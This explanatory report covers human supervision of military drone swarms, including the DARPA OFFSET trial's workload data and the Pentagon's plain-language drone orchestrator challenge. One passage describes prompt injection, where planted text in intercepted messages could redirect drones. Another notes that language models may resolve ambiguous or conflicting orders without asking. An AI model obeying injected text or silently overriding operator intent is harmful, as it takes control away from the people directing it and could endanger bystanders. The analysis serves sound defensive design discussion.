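*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans air strikes under hard limits, such as bringing crews home, keeping a fuel reserve and staying out of closed airspace. It can also recommend standing down. In a wargame simulator, a planner trained without these limits earned the highest score but broke at least one of them in 44% of its test missions. Another method, designed to keep the average violation rate low, could meet its target yet break limits at almost four times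 the allowed rate in a single scenario. The new method restricts the planner to options that pass a separate risk model's check. Its estimated violation rate stayed at or below 5% in all five scenarios.

To show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5% of the time, testers need at least 59 runs without a violation, because a plan that fails 5% of the time would pass 59 runs in a row with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The result holds only for situations like those in the simulator. Bagci and colleagues point out that a clean record is not enough on its own, because software that always recommends standing down would have one too.

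The software can help reviewers by giving reasons for choosing a weapon, but those reasons won't include a factor it never checked. A list of what it has and has not checked, with an entry such as "cloud over target: not checked", would be more useful to a reviewer than a fluent explanation. Where a check is simple, the software should do it and remove unsuitable weapons before anyone sees them.

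Another remedy is to make operators commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents identified the aircraft before getting advice, but the purpose was to measure how advice changed their answers. Their experiment does not show whether people decide better this way than when the advice comes first. For a full battle plan, an operator who spends 19 minutes composing one before seeing the machine's has lost most of the benefit of the software. A quicker version would ask the operator to note two or three conditions that would rule a plan out, such as cloud over the target or no tanker within reach, before the ranked list appears. Even then, an operator could become attached to a first impression and dismiss a better plan.

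## One person supervising a hundred robots: the OFFSET field trial

In November 2021, DARPA tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base in Tennessee. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two people who took turns commanding one of the swarms, and concluded that a single person can. Their data also suggest that the number of robots mattered less to the commander than how often something went wrong.

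### Fan-out

The number of robots that one person can operate at the same time is known as fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how long a robot stays useful on its own and how long the operator needs to set it going again. The usual formula is

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time to service it) + 1

Say a drone can search by itself for 90 seconds, and then the operator needs 10 seconds to give it a new area. In those 90 seconds the operator can service nine other drones, so the fan-out is 90 ÷ 10 + 1 = 10.

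This assumes that the operator turns to each drone at the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that drones often have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. If a drone waits 8 seconds on average before each service, the fan-out falls to

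90 ÷ (10 + 8) + 1 = 6

Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. With highly automated drones that needed help only in exceptional cases, the waits still cut it by 36%. More automation shortens the queue of drones waiting for help, but an operator with little to do may stop paying attention.

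Even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit. In the first example, ten drones would keep the operator busy every second, but studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that performance drops significantly when people are busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone takes up 10 seconds in every 100, so the operator would reach 70% with seven drones, without counting any waiting time.

Fan-out also depends on the operator's beliefs. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time the operator thinks it can. If our operator doesn't trust the drone and checks it after 40 seconds, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 5. An operator who trusts it too much and comes back after 150 seconds leaves it idle for a minute. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models both predicted more robots than people managed.

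### One order for many robots

If the operator attended to a hundred drones one at a time, for 10 seconds each, every drone would have to work alone for 16 and a half minutes between turns. The batteries of the drones at Fort Campbell lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

An operator can control more drones by giving orders to groups. If an order takes 10 seconds and goes to 20 drones that plan their own routes, five orders cover a hundred drones in under a minute. The operator's effort then depends on the number of groups, and adding drones to a group adds almost no work. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023) write in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* that fan-out no longer applies when an operator treats the whole swarm as a single entity. Leaving a swarm alone for a while can even help, because robots that are still spreading out or converging on a destination need time to settle, and a new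 order can make them start again.

Fan-out matters again whenever the operator has to deal with a single robot, for instance because it is stuck or the job needs precise positioning. Walker and colleagues report that this happened often in the later stages of missions, as software and communications failures mounted. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found that group orders are necessary at large scale but reduce the operator's ability to see and direct individual robots.

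### The sand table and the dispatcher

The Fort Campbell trial was the last in a DARPA programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which began in 2017. The programme aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 robots for missions in cities. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team that built a complete system. Adams and colleagues studied the Raytheon BBN team, which used small quadcopters and wheeled rovers that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each.

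The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a sand table, a three-dimensional model that he or she could turn, enlarge or drag closer with hand controllers. SIFT, the company that designed the interface, chose virtual reality because a flat map shows the sides of buildings poorly and cannot easily separate a drone on the third floor from a rover on the street. The commander could also look through walls at a floor plan. Pointing at a robot brought up an icon with its battery level, radio contact and current task. When a robot found an enemy, a ring on the model marked the distance within which that enemy could disable robots.

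Orders took the form of "tactics", prepared behaviours such as searching a building, surrounding it or following another robot. To have drones look at a building from all sides:

1. The commander points at the building and selects the tactic "Surveil". This can take as few as two clicks.
2. A central program, the dispatcher, works out what the tactic requires. In an example from Walker and colleagues, it needs five drones: one whose camera points down at the roof, and four whose cameras point ahead at the walls.
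3. It picks suitable drones, considering how close they are and what they are already doing.
4. Each drone plans its own route and flies to its place.
5. A drone whose battery runs low can call for a replacement and go home.
6. The tactic stays on a list at the commander's left, where the commander can cancel it. If it fails, a synthetic voice announces "Surveil failed".

The commander chose the tactic and could also name the robots individually, which gave more control but took longer. Otherwise, the dispatcher assigned robots without requiring approval and then displayed the assignments, which is about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

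Even two clicks per building would have been slow at the start of a mission, so the team wrote a plan beforehand and tested it in a simulator. The plan floated above the sand table as a tree of tactics, and some branches had a red button that sent out every robot assigned to them. Different parts of the town had separate buttons, so the commander could stagger the launches and reduce the risk of collisions.

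Other features limited what the commander had to watch. Sounds and vibrations in the hand controllers alerted the commander to important events, such as the loss of a robot, and a panel counted the robots available. The software hid minor discoveries, such as building numbers, unless the commander wanted to see them.

Commanders issued an average of 147 tactics per shift at Fort Campbell, compared with 33 at an earlier trial. In a two-hour shift, that would be one every 49 seconds, so commanders did much more than start a plan and watch it.

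### Two hours on 16 November

The commander worked in a cold room on the second floor of a cinder-block building, able to hear the drones take off but not to see them. The robots' task was to search the town for information, use it to find a high-value target, and then secure that target. On 16 November important visitors came to watch, and the team planned to launch all 91 of its physical robots at once and keep as many as possible moving for half an hour. Adams and colleagues reconstruct the shift from logs:

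- *10:00.* The commander loads a plan with eight tactics and launches it within seconds. So many robots set off together that they block one another's routes.
- *10:03.* Normally a commander would wait for the robots to find their own way out. With the visitors watching, this one starts issuing new tactics to clear the blockages and get more robots moving.
- *10:07.* The commander's estimated workload peaks. Some drones are still stuck over the launch area. Others are coming back, and the commander is trying to find out whether they have finished their tasks or a simulated enemy has disabled them.
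- *10:15.* A team member walks through the launch area with a Bluetooth device that "revives" disabled drones, and others change batteries. The commander prepares the next orders.
- *10:20.* The commander sends out larger groups, which causes more blockages. Meanwhile simulated enemies keep disabling robots.
- *10:35.* Most of the visitors leave. The commander has just issued a tactic meant for almost 60 robots.
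- *10:43.* The commander spends over three and a half minutes in overload while trying to establish how many robots still work and which drones need new batteries.
- *10:53.* The commander loads the second phase of the plan and launches it a minute later. From then on the orders are mostly smaller, such as seven drones at a time or between one and four rovers.

Two of the hardest moments, at 10:07 and 10:43, came when the commander had to work out the condition of individual robots. In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams says that workload rose while a commander was preparing a tactic and fell once it was issued, but hardly changed when the commander launched a mission plan. One of the commanders agreed that plans took little work, but also felt very anxious at the start, when pressing one wrong button could have serious consequences.

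The early rush also shows why it can be better to leave a swarm alone. The robots could resolve many blockages by themselves, but the commander intervened early because an audience was waiting, and a commander under fire might be just as impatient.

### 12,181 estimates of workload

A questionnaire after the mission would have missed such peaks, so Adams and colleagues fitted the commander with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these signals to estimate the load from thinking, speaking, listening and moving. It then added a figure for visual load and combined them all into a score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue.

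Across 12 shifts, the researchers obtained 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 were in overload. The correct share is 3.1%, but they report 3.2% because they divided the 377 by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. No estimate was low enough to count as underload.

The abstract nevertheless states that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions can be right, because a commander whose score rises above 60 for 20 seconds at a time can cross the threshold often without spending long above it. At five seconds each, the 377 estimates add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours, but they occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. Later accounts have given only one description or the other. Oregon State University announced that one person could supervise the swarm without "undue workload", whereas *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites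 the same trial as an example of workload repeatedly crossing the threshold.

The average also combines very different shifts. The table covers the eight measured shifts at the training site, with percentages calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Shift | Commander | Physical robots | Simulated robots | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov | B | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
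| 14 Nov | A | 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16 Nov | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, midday | B | 118 planned, later 81 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 Nov, afternoon | A | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 Nov, morning | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, afternoon | A and B (only A measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

On 16 November, the commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates from the 35 minutes when the visitors were watching, and in about 5% of the later estimates. Two days earlier, there was almost no overload with about as many physical robots, although the commander was different.

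The highest share of overload estimates, 9.5%, came from commander A in a session on 11 November with only 26 simulated vehicles and no physical robots. The team was practising in a hotel conference room because of rain. The figure is less reliable because the microphone was missing that day. Still, swarm size was a poor predictor of overload at Fort Campbell.

### The network failure of 17 November

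The robots, the dispatcher and the commander's interface communicated over a private mobile-phone network. On 17 November the network kept failing for the first hour and a half of the midday shift. Each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart every robot and the dispatcher. Wind gusts reached 28 miles an hour, stronger than any the team had flown in before.

At 12:37 commander B prepared a test flight of two drones, and the interface crashed. The longest overload of the trial lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, between 12:44 and 12:48, with an average score of 65. Meanwhile, the team restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander wrote orders that would not go through. Half an hour later the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the score mostly stayed in the normal range. This is probably the trial's best evidence that a large swarm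 is easier to command than a small one when only the large one is working properly.

The physical drones finally took off at 13:31. Almost at once, drones of the oldest model began to fall, probably because of the wind. The commander could not see this on the sand table because it was not receiving the robots' positions, and could not issue orders until someone fixed the connection. Meanwhile, other team members were asking for the drones to come back. At 13:37, the commander began trying to recall the remaining drones of the oldest model.

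Adams says in the interview that overload lasted only a few minutes, and that the commanders told her they had never felt unable to continue. Four minutes is short compared with a three-hour shift, but it is a large part of a drone's 10 to 20 minutes in the air. How much the overload matters also depends on what else is happening at the time.

Commander A's comments in the paper are also less reassuring than the interview. The commander felt "red lined" when the dispatcher was unreliable and every robot had to be chosen by hand. In one early shift, the dispatcher was assigning real and simulated drones to the same tactics, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones individually, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety staff near the launch area. At another time, the positions on the sand table were at least half a minute old, long enough for a drone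 flying at five metres a second to move 150 metres. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The British headquarters staff of 2007 could check a late position by calling somebody on the radio, but a commander can't check a quadcopter's position that way when the network is down.

### How many people, and how many robots

Both commanders had helped to develop the system. They had been on the project since 2017, used the interface for three to eight hours a week, and considered themselves good at video games. They could also repair some faults themselves. When the interface did not display a tactic on 17 November, the commander fixed it during the shift, which a soldier with a few weeks' training could not do. The trial therefore shows what an expert can do with the system but provides little evidence of how long it takes to become an expert.

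Only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but other people changed batteries, watched for danger to people on the ground, ran the dispatcher and revived disabled drones. The experimenter relayed messages, and a team leader sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, because they had to turn their attention away from the virtual town to work out what someone wanted and then find their place again.

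Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the work differently, among five roles. The "swarm commander" followed events without giving the robots orders, an operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "health engineer" looked after the network and individual robots. Two further roles covered operations and support in the field. Under this arrangement, somebody other than the operator could have investigated the stuck drones on 16 November. An army that wants to reduce personnel should count all of these jobs, because having one commander for a hundred robots saves far fewer people if a dozen others have to stand by to change batteries.

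In the shifts that Adams and colleagues measured, a lone commander never had more than 93 physical robots in operation, and the totals above 100 included simulated robots. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reported that one person at Fort Campbell had directed 130 robots, and Walker and colleagues give a maximum of 226 under one commander. The team planned to use 118 physical robots on 17 November, but network failures kept them on the ground. The largest physical swarm, with 140 robots, had two commanders, who divided the town between them. Commander A found this easier than working alone and commander B found it harder, but the researchers recorded only commander A's workload.

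The simulated robots made the test easier in some ways, because they always carried out their orders and never blocked one another. But they also made the job harder when the commander had to tell them apart from real ones.

Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for the enemies, civilians and bombs, so the robots didn't have to recognise people or weapons. To disable an enemy, one or more robots had to come close enough to exchange a Bluetooth signal. A cheap camera can read such tags reliably, and a robot that read one looked up its number and reported exactly what it stood for. The commander therefore never faced an uncertain identification like those that misled the crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognition errors, or a display of how confident the software is, might increase the workload. Checking by eye would also have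 been hard. In earlier trials the team had found live video of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the network had little spare capacity. Inside buildings, the robots had no connection at all.

OFFSET was therefore a good test of whether one person can move a large swarm around a town and keep track of it, but not of whether that person could properly judge a hundred robots' targets. If each of 100 robots reported one possible enemy an hour and the commander spent 30 seconds looking at each report, the checking would take 50 minutes of every hour.

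### How far to trust the scores

The algorithm had learned from laboratory data on people supervising a single simulated aircraft, and the researchers kept the overload threshold from that work. At Fort Campbell, an eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model of the single-aircraft task for visual load. This is a serious gap, because a commander looking for one stuck drone among ninety is mostly using the eyes, and the score could not rise with that visual load. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values from a typical range.

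Stress caused errors in the other direction. The algorithm estimates physical effort partly from heart rate and breathing, which also rise when a person is nervous. At 10:43 on 16 November it estimated the commander's physical load at 63 out of 100, although the commander was mostly standing and moving the hand controllers. The overall score for that minute was just under 61, so a more realistic figure for physical effort would probably have brought it below the threshold. Some of the 377 overloads may have been stress or fatigue, while the missing visual data may have hidden others. The researchers cannot tell how far the two errors cancel out.

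The commanders' own ratings averaged 33, compared with 47 for the algorithm's scores. But the two scales need not match, and people may be slow to admit in front of colleagues and visitors that they are struggling. The experimenter was also distracted on 17 November and missed the rating due at around 12:40, when the algorithm's score was high. Still, both methods gave their highest average at the training site on 16 November, which suggests that the algorithm was detecting a real effect.

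The evaluation also measured workload rather than mission performance. Walker and colleagues report that the swarm searched every building in play and identified various threats, and that the interface let one person accomplish at least parts of the scenario. There was no second group using an ordinary map display, so nobody can tell how much of this was due to virtual reality and how much to the mission plans and the dispatcher.

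### Laboratory studies of changing swarms and novice operators

At Fort Campbell the number of working robots rose and fell sharply as drones launched, ran out of power or met an enemy. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones flying across a screen. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7. The researchers varied how much the number of drones changed from one clip to the next.

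After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload higher than when the number had stayed the same throughout. For example, 12 drones felt like more work to someone who had just watched 14. After a small increase, the ratings tended to be the same or lower, as if people had eased into the task. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. With changes of eight or more drones, the effect on the ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

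Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level, but the ratings moved closer to it. They conclude that a large change "resets" the operator, which is a reasonable guess, though participants did describe large increases as stressful. The task was also pure monitoring, which software could do better because it can easily detect when a robot disappears. The commander on 16 November, by contrast, could see the number of available robots on the panel but needed to know why some had stopped and what to do about it.

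A second study bears on the question of who could do the job. Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, in *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, gave 16 people something else to do while they directed three simulated drones. Players ran through a virtual city collecting treasure while enemies chased them, and the drones showed them where other people were. This is closer to the position of an infantry soldier than the commander's quiet room was. Each participant tried five arrangements:

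- no drones
- drawing a route for each drone
- shading an area on a tablet for all the drones to search
- shading an area while the software added its own priorities
- leaving the drones to decide for themselves.

The eight novices, who had played video games for less than 1,000 hours, scored best when the drones were fully autonomous, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with drawing routes. The eight experienced players did slightly better when they shared control with the software, but that difference was not significant. Sharing control also reduced the number of commands people gave.

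Nearly everyone preferred to shade areas, and only one novice preferred drones that needed no instructions. Designers who relied on novices' preferences would therefore have given most of them a method they scored worse with. The study had eight people in each group and about an hour of training, so it cannot show whether the novices would have caught up with practice. But if their results hold for soldiers, a new swarm commander might do better at first with fewer ways to intervene than the two developers had at Fort Campbell, at least until a drone has a problem that only a person can fix.

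## Ordering mixed drone fleets in plain language: the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell chose tactics from menus. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered companies up to $100 million for software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, that would let an ordinary soldier or sailor direct a fleet of drones by describing what it should do. Instead of learning a menu, the operator would speak or type an order, which the software would have to interpret and turn into instructions for aircraft, boats and ground robots from different makers.

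### The prize challenge

The Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) launched the competition on 13 January. DIU brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and DAWG took over an earlier effort to buy thousands of small drones quickly. In the launch notice, Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), they asked for software that accepts voice, text and touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG, wanted people to command drones in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus.

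Companies had until 25 January to apply. The competition is a series of increasingly difficult "sprints". A company that fails one is out, and no company can join after the first. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes guidance that gave the chosen companies 10 days to be ready for testing. The plan was for five phases over six months, starting with software alone and ending with live trials, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) reports that the later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". So the Pentagon wants the same interface to handle both formation flying and attacks.

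Elon Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered the Pentagon contest, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). OpenAI joined as a partner of two defence companies, but only to translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, not to operate the swarm or choose targets (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). Google's entry succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

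On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the challenge was complete. By early December no results had appeared. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL in the programme's leadership, on capabilities that "cut operator workload", but does not give workload measurements or the number of vehicles per operator. The most useful figure would be how often a fleet did something its operator had not intended, because a company could pass every sprint with clear orders from rested operators and still have software that misinterprets orders given in a hurry.

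### One order, from sentence to vehicles

AI Spectrum India describes the sort of order the Pentagon has in mind, which would tell the drones to scan a coastline, prioritise fast-moving objects, keep radio silence, avoid a zone and report within minutes. The software would put the order into a standard command format, choose actions from "platform playbooks" for the different vehicles, and keep a log for later review. In an invented example, an operator says, "Watch the coast from the lighthouse to the river mouth. Prioritise fast boats. Keep radio silence, stay out of the fishing zone, and report within five minutes."

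1. *Words.* Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. *Places.* The software finds the lighthouse and the river mouth on its map, 60 kilometres apart, and looks up the boundary of the fishing zone.
3. *Constraints.* It separates what the fleet should achieve (a watch on the coast) from the limits it must respect (no transmissions, no entry to the zone).
4. *Tasks.* A drone's camera can cover 20 kilometres of shore, so the software divides the coast into three stations.
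5. *Vehicles.* Each drone can fly for 120 minutes but spends 40 of them travelling to and from its station, which leaves 80 minutes of watching. Charging takes another 30 minutes, so a drone needs 150 minutes for every 80 on station:

   drones needed = 3 stations × 150 ÷ 80 ≈ 5.6

The software therefore assigns six.
6. *Confirmation.* The operator sees the plan and accepts, changes or cancels it.
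7. *Action.* The drones take off, and the software logs the order, its interpretation and the operator's answer.

Before confirming, the operator should see the three stations, the routes and the edge of the fishing zone on a map. The operator should also know how many drones the plan uses, since a unit that owns six would have none left for anything else. The operator also needs to know what the drones will do if they lose contact.

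A useful confirmation would state how the software has interpreted the order, for instance "No drone will transmit, even if it sees a fast boat". If the software only repeated "keep radio silence", the operator would agree even if it had misinterpreted the order. The table shows how much room for interpretation this short order leaves.

| Phrase | One reading | Another reading | What could go wrong |
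|---|---|---|---|
| "Watch the coast" | Look out to sea | Look at the beaches | The cameras face the wrong way as a boat approaches |
| "Fast boats" | Boats above 20 knots | The fastest boats in sight | On a quiet day, a drone follows a fishing boat doing eight knots |
| "Keep radio silence" | Never transmit | Transmit only to report a fast boat | A drone films a landing and tells nobody |
| "Stay out of the fishing zone" | No vehicle may enter, at any height | No boat may enter | A drone flies low over fishing crews |
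| "Report within five minutes" | Five minutes after seeing a boat | Five minutes after the order | A drone breaks silence to report that it has seen nothing |

The order also contradicts itself, because a drone that keeps complete radio silence usually cannot report within five minutes. A sailor would probably ask which instruction mattered more, but a language model might choose one without asking. Strachan warns in *Team Players*, an article on language interfaces for underwater and surface vehicles, that language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, while robots need precise instructions.

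But asking about every gap would tire the operator, who might as well use a menu as answer ten questions about one sentence. A sensible rule would be to ask only when two plausible readings lead to different actions and one of those actions would be damaging or hard to undo. For example, the software can guess the drones' altitude but should ask about the radio silence.

### Two of the Pentagon's own examples

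The difficulty also appears in orders that the DIU itself used to illustrate the project. One, quoted by Strachan, is "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." If the operator wants the drone to stay below the horizon of the ship's radar, physics gets in the way. A common approximation for the distance at which a radar can see an object over the sea is

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √object height)

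with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can see a drone at 100 metres from about 60 kilometres away. To hide below the horizon at 20 kilometres, the drone would have to fly about 15 centimetres above the waves. The software could keep the distance and hope that the radar misses a small drone, or fall back beyond 60 kilometres and perhaps lose sight of the ship. It could also take "avoid radar exposure" to mean that the drone should leave its own radar off. An experienced operator might know which was intended, but the software should at least report that it cannot stay at 20 kilometres and out of the radar's view.

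Another example tells the vehicles to save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order does not define a threat or specify what to do if one crosses. A soldier would know from the rest of the mission whether to report, withdraw or shoot. If the software's playbook includes attacks, the wrong response could kill someone.

Defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and not control the drones' behaviour, according to The Decoder. This restriction is useful because it lets ordinary software plan the routes and reject any that enter a forbidden area. But the translation determines which area is forbidden, so if the language model picks the wrong fishing zone, the route planner will keep the drones out of that zone and its checks will find no error.

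An enemy could also try to influence the translation. Strachan warns of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text that a language model treats as an instruction. If the software reads intercepted messages to update its picture of the coast, one might contain an order to move the drones elsewhere. A design could guard against this by accepting orders only from an identified operator and treating all other text as information, but language models do not always keep the two apart.

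### What one approval covers

An approval at the start is probably enough for a coast watch, because the operator can correct most mistakes later. Mistakes in an attack are harder to correct. NextGen Defense describes a company video of Fury, an orchestrator made by Scout AI. After the software confirmed a person's order, ground vehicles moved to hidden positions and launched drones. The drones searched for a target, one of them attacked it, and another watched and wrote a report. The description includes no second approval between finding the target and striking it. If there was none, the operator approved the attack before anyone had seen what the drones would find.

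A Pentagon test on 8 January shows how unclear such accounts can be. One lead drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks within seconds of one another. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets. Both accounts could be true if the operator marked the tanks and the lead drone then recognised them, but someone who saw only the video would think the lead drone had chosen the targets.

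An operator approving an attack should therefore see what the approval covers. "Destroy these three tanks", with a picture of each, is a much narrower permission than "destroy any tanks in the valley". Under the second order, the software still has to distinguish tanks from bulldozers.

### Speaking, drawing and clicking

Speech is most useful when the operator's hands and eyes are busy. Breaking Defense points out that people under stress talk faster than they type, and that soldiers in combat would rather watch for danger than look at a screen. Primordial Labs, which makes a voice interface called Anura, says it has tested voice-operated drones in the field for Army special operators. The Space Force wants voice control for ground robots that move supplies. In a request published by G2Xchange, it argues that graphical interfaces add to the operator's mental burden, especially in noisy places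 where manual controls are impractical. Noise is an odd reason to choose speech, because it interferes with a microphone more than with a touchscreen, and heavy gloves or a load to carry would be better reasons.

The other main attraction of plain language is that it requires less training. The Pentagon wants any service member to be able to give the orders, whereas both OFFSET commanders had years of practice. Plain language would also have helped the British planners of 2007, who struggled to find the right tools in their software. But a menu also shows users what the system can do. Someone giving spoken orders has to know already that drones can surround a building, or that they can't stay up for six hours. An untrained soldier may ask for something the drones can't do, or not think to ask for something useful that they can.

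Supporters also argue that one order in plain language can direct vehicles from many makers. War on the Rocks reports that each US service still follows its own technical frameworks for autonomous systems, which makes coordination between them difficult, so this would be a gain. However, most of the gain would come from the common software, which could work just as well with a map interface. At Fort Campbell, one set of menus already controlled both quadcopters and wheeled rovers.

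Maps are much better than speech for exact boundaries. Suppose an operator wants to keep drones away from a hospital and reads out the four corners of the area, each as an eight-digit grid reference. That makes 32 digits. If the software hears each one correctly 99.5% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.995³² ≈ 15%

The error rate is invented, and real errors would cluster in noisy moments, but even a rate that sounds excellent can spoil a long string of numbers. A mistake in the first digit of a pair of coordinates would move a corner by tens of kilometres, which anyone would notice on a map, but a mistake in the third digit would move it by hundreds of metres, and a busy operator might well confirm it. The operator could instead draw the area with a finger or a mouse in a few seconds and see at once whether the hospital was inside it.

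Speech recognition has improved a great deal, but Breaking Defense judged in January that voice control was probably the project's biggest challenge. Strachan reports that the Naval Research Laboratory has studied differences in pronunciation so that machines can recognize speech in different accents and dialects. The laboratory has also combined speech with gestures, touch and visual displays. This combination seems the most promising approach. An operator could say "stay out of here" while drawing a line, or "shadow that vessel" while touching its symbol. The competition's rules allow this, since they call for touch as well as voice and text. People in a quiet headquarters with a large screen might speak very little, while a soldier behind a wall might give the whole order by voice and look at the map only to confirm it.

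### When the radio link fails

While an enemy is jamming the radio, no interface can give the human the "clear understanding of what the system is doing and why" that Donovan wanted at all times. The DIU is more realistic in its guidance. It expects links to come and go, and may eventually require the software to run without access to distant computers. According to NextGen Defense, the software must also keep working without satellite navigation. The DIU wants the display to show whether the operator can reach the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control".

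Suppose a jammer cuts off contact with one of the coastal drones at 14:00. By 14:10, a drone that flies at 90 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of its last reported position, a circle of about 700 square kilometres. If it is following its plan, it is probably still circling over its station. The screen should therefore show the last position with its age, the planned route and the growing circle of possible positions. An ordinary symbol at the last position would look like a current report, as the late symbols did on the British headquarters' maps.

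Whether the operator can stop a silent drone depends on why it is silent. A drone that is keeping radio silence by choice can still listen, so a broadcast order to come home may reach it. But the drone will not answer, so the screen can show only "recall sent", not "recalled". If the drone is effectively jammed, the order does not arrive. The display should distinguish these cases, although the operator may not know at first whether a silent drone is keeping radio silence, jammed or sunk.

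Whatever the operator wants a jammed drone to do, someone has to decide before it takes off. The main choices are:

- *Carry on.* This suits a coast watch, but nobody can correct a misunderstood order until the drone is back in contact.
- *Come home.* Mistakes end sooner, but an enemy can clear the whole coast of drones with one jammer.
- *Carry on for a limited time.* The drone might watch for another 20 minutes and then leave, which limits both problems without removing either.
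- *Keep watching but lose permission to attack.* The drone can go on collecting information, while a strike needs an approval from, say, the last two minutes.

Even two minutes is long for a moving target. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in that time and can drive from an empty road into a village. A shorter limit would be safer for the villagers but would let more enemy trucks escape. The limit could be longer for fixed targets such as bridges, if somebody has considered who might be crossing.

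Jamming satellite navigation also makes the operator's boundaries less reliable. If a drone's estimate of its position drifts by 2% of the distance flown, the estimate could be off by 600 metres after 30 kilometres. A drone told to stay 200 metres away from a hospital might then fly over it while its log showed that it had complied. The software could widen the forbidden area as the uncertainty grew, and show the operator the wider boundary before launch.

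### Small swarms in Ukraine, and the LUCAS pilot

Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025, and those units operate them one at a time, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. American commanders do not think they can spare enough people to operate drones this way.

There are exceptions in Ukraine. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that one Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. The unit usually flew three drones together, one for reconnaissance and two carrying small bombs, and had flown at most eight. The team had three people, a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. Without the software, the same job would have taken nine.

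This saves six people, but a team flying three drones still needs one person per drone. With eight drones, the same team would have nearly three per person. That is far fewer than the dozens of robots one commander controlled at Fort Campbell, where the enemies were simulated. The Ukrainian figures come from a single unit, but they are better evidence of what a swarm can do in a war, because the unit had reason to stop using software that did not help.

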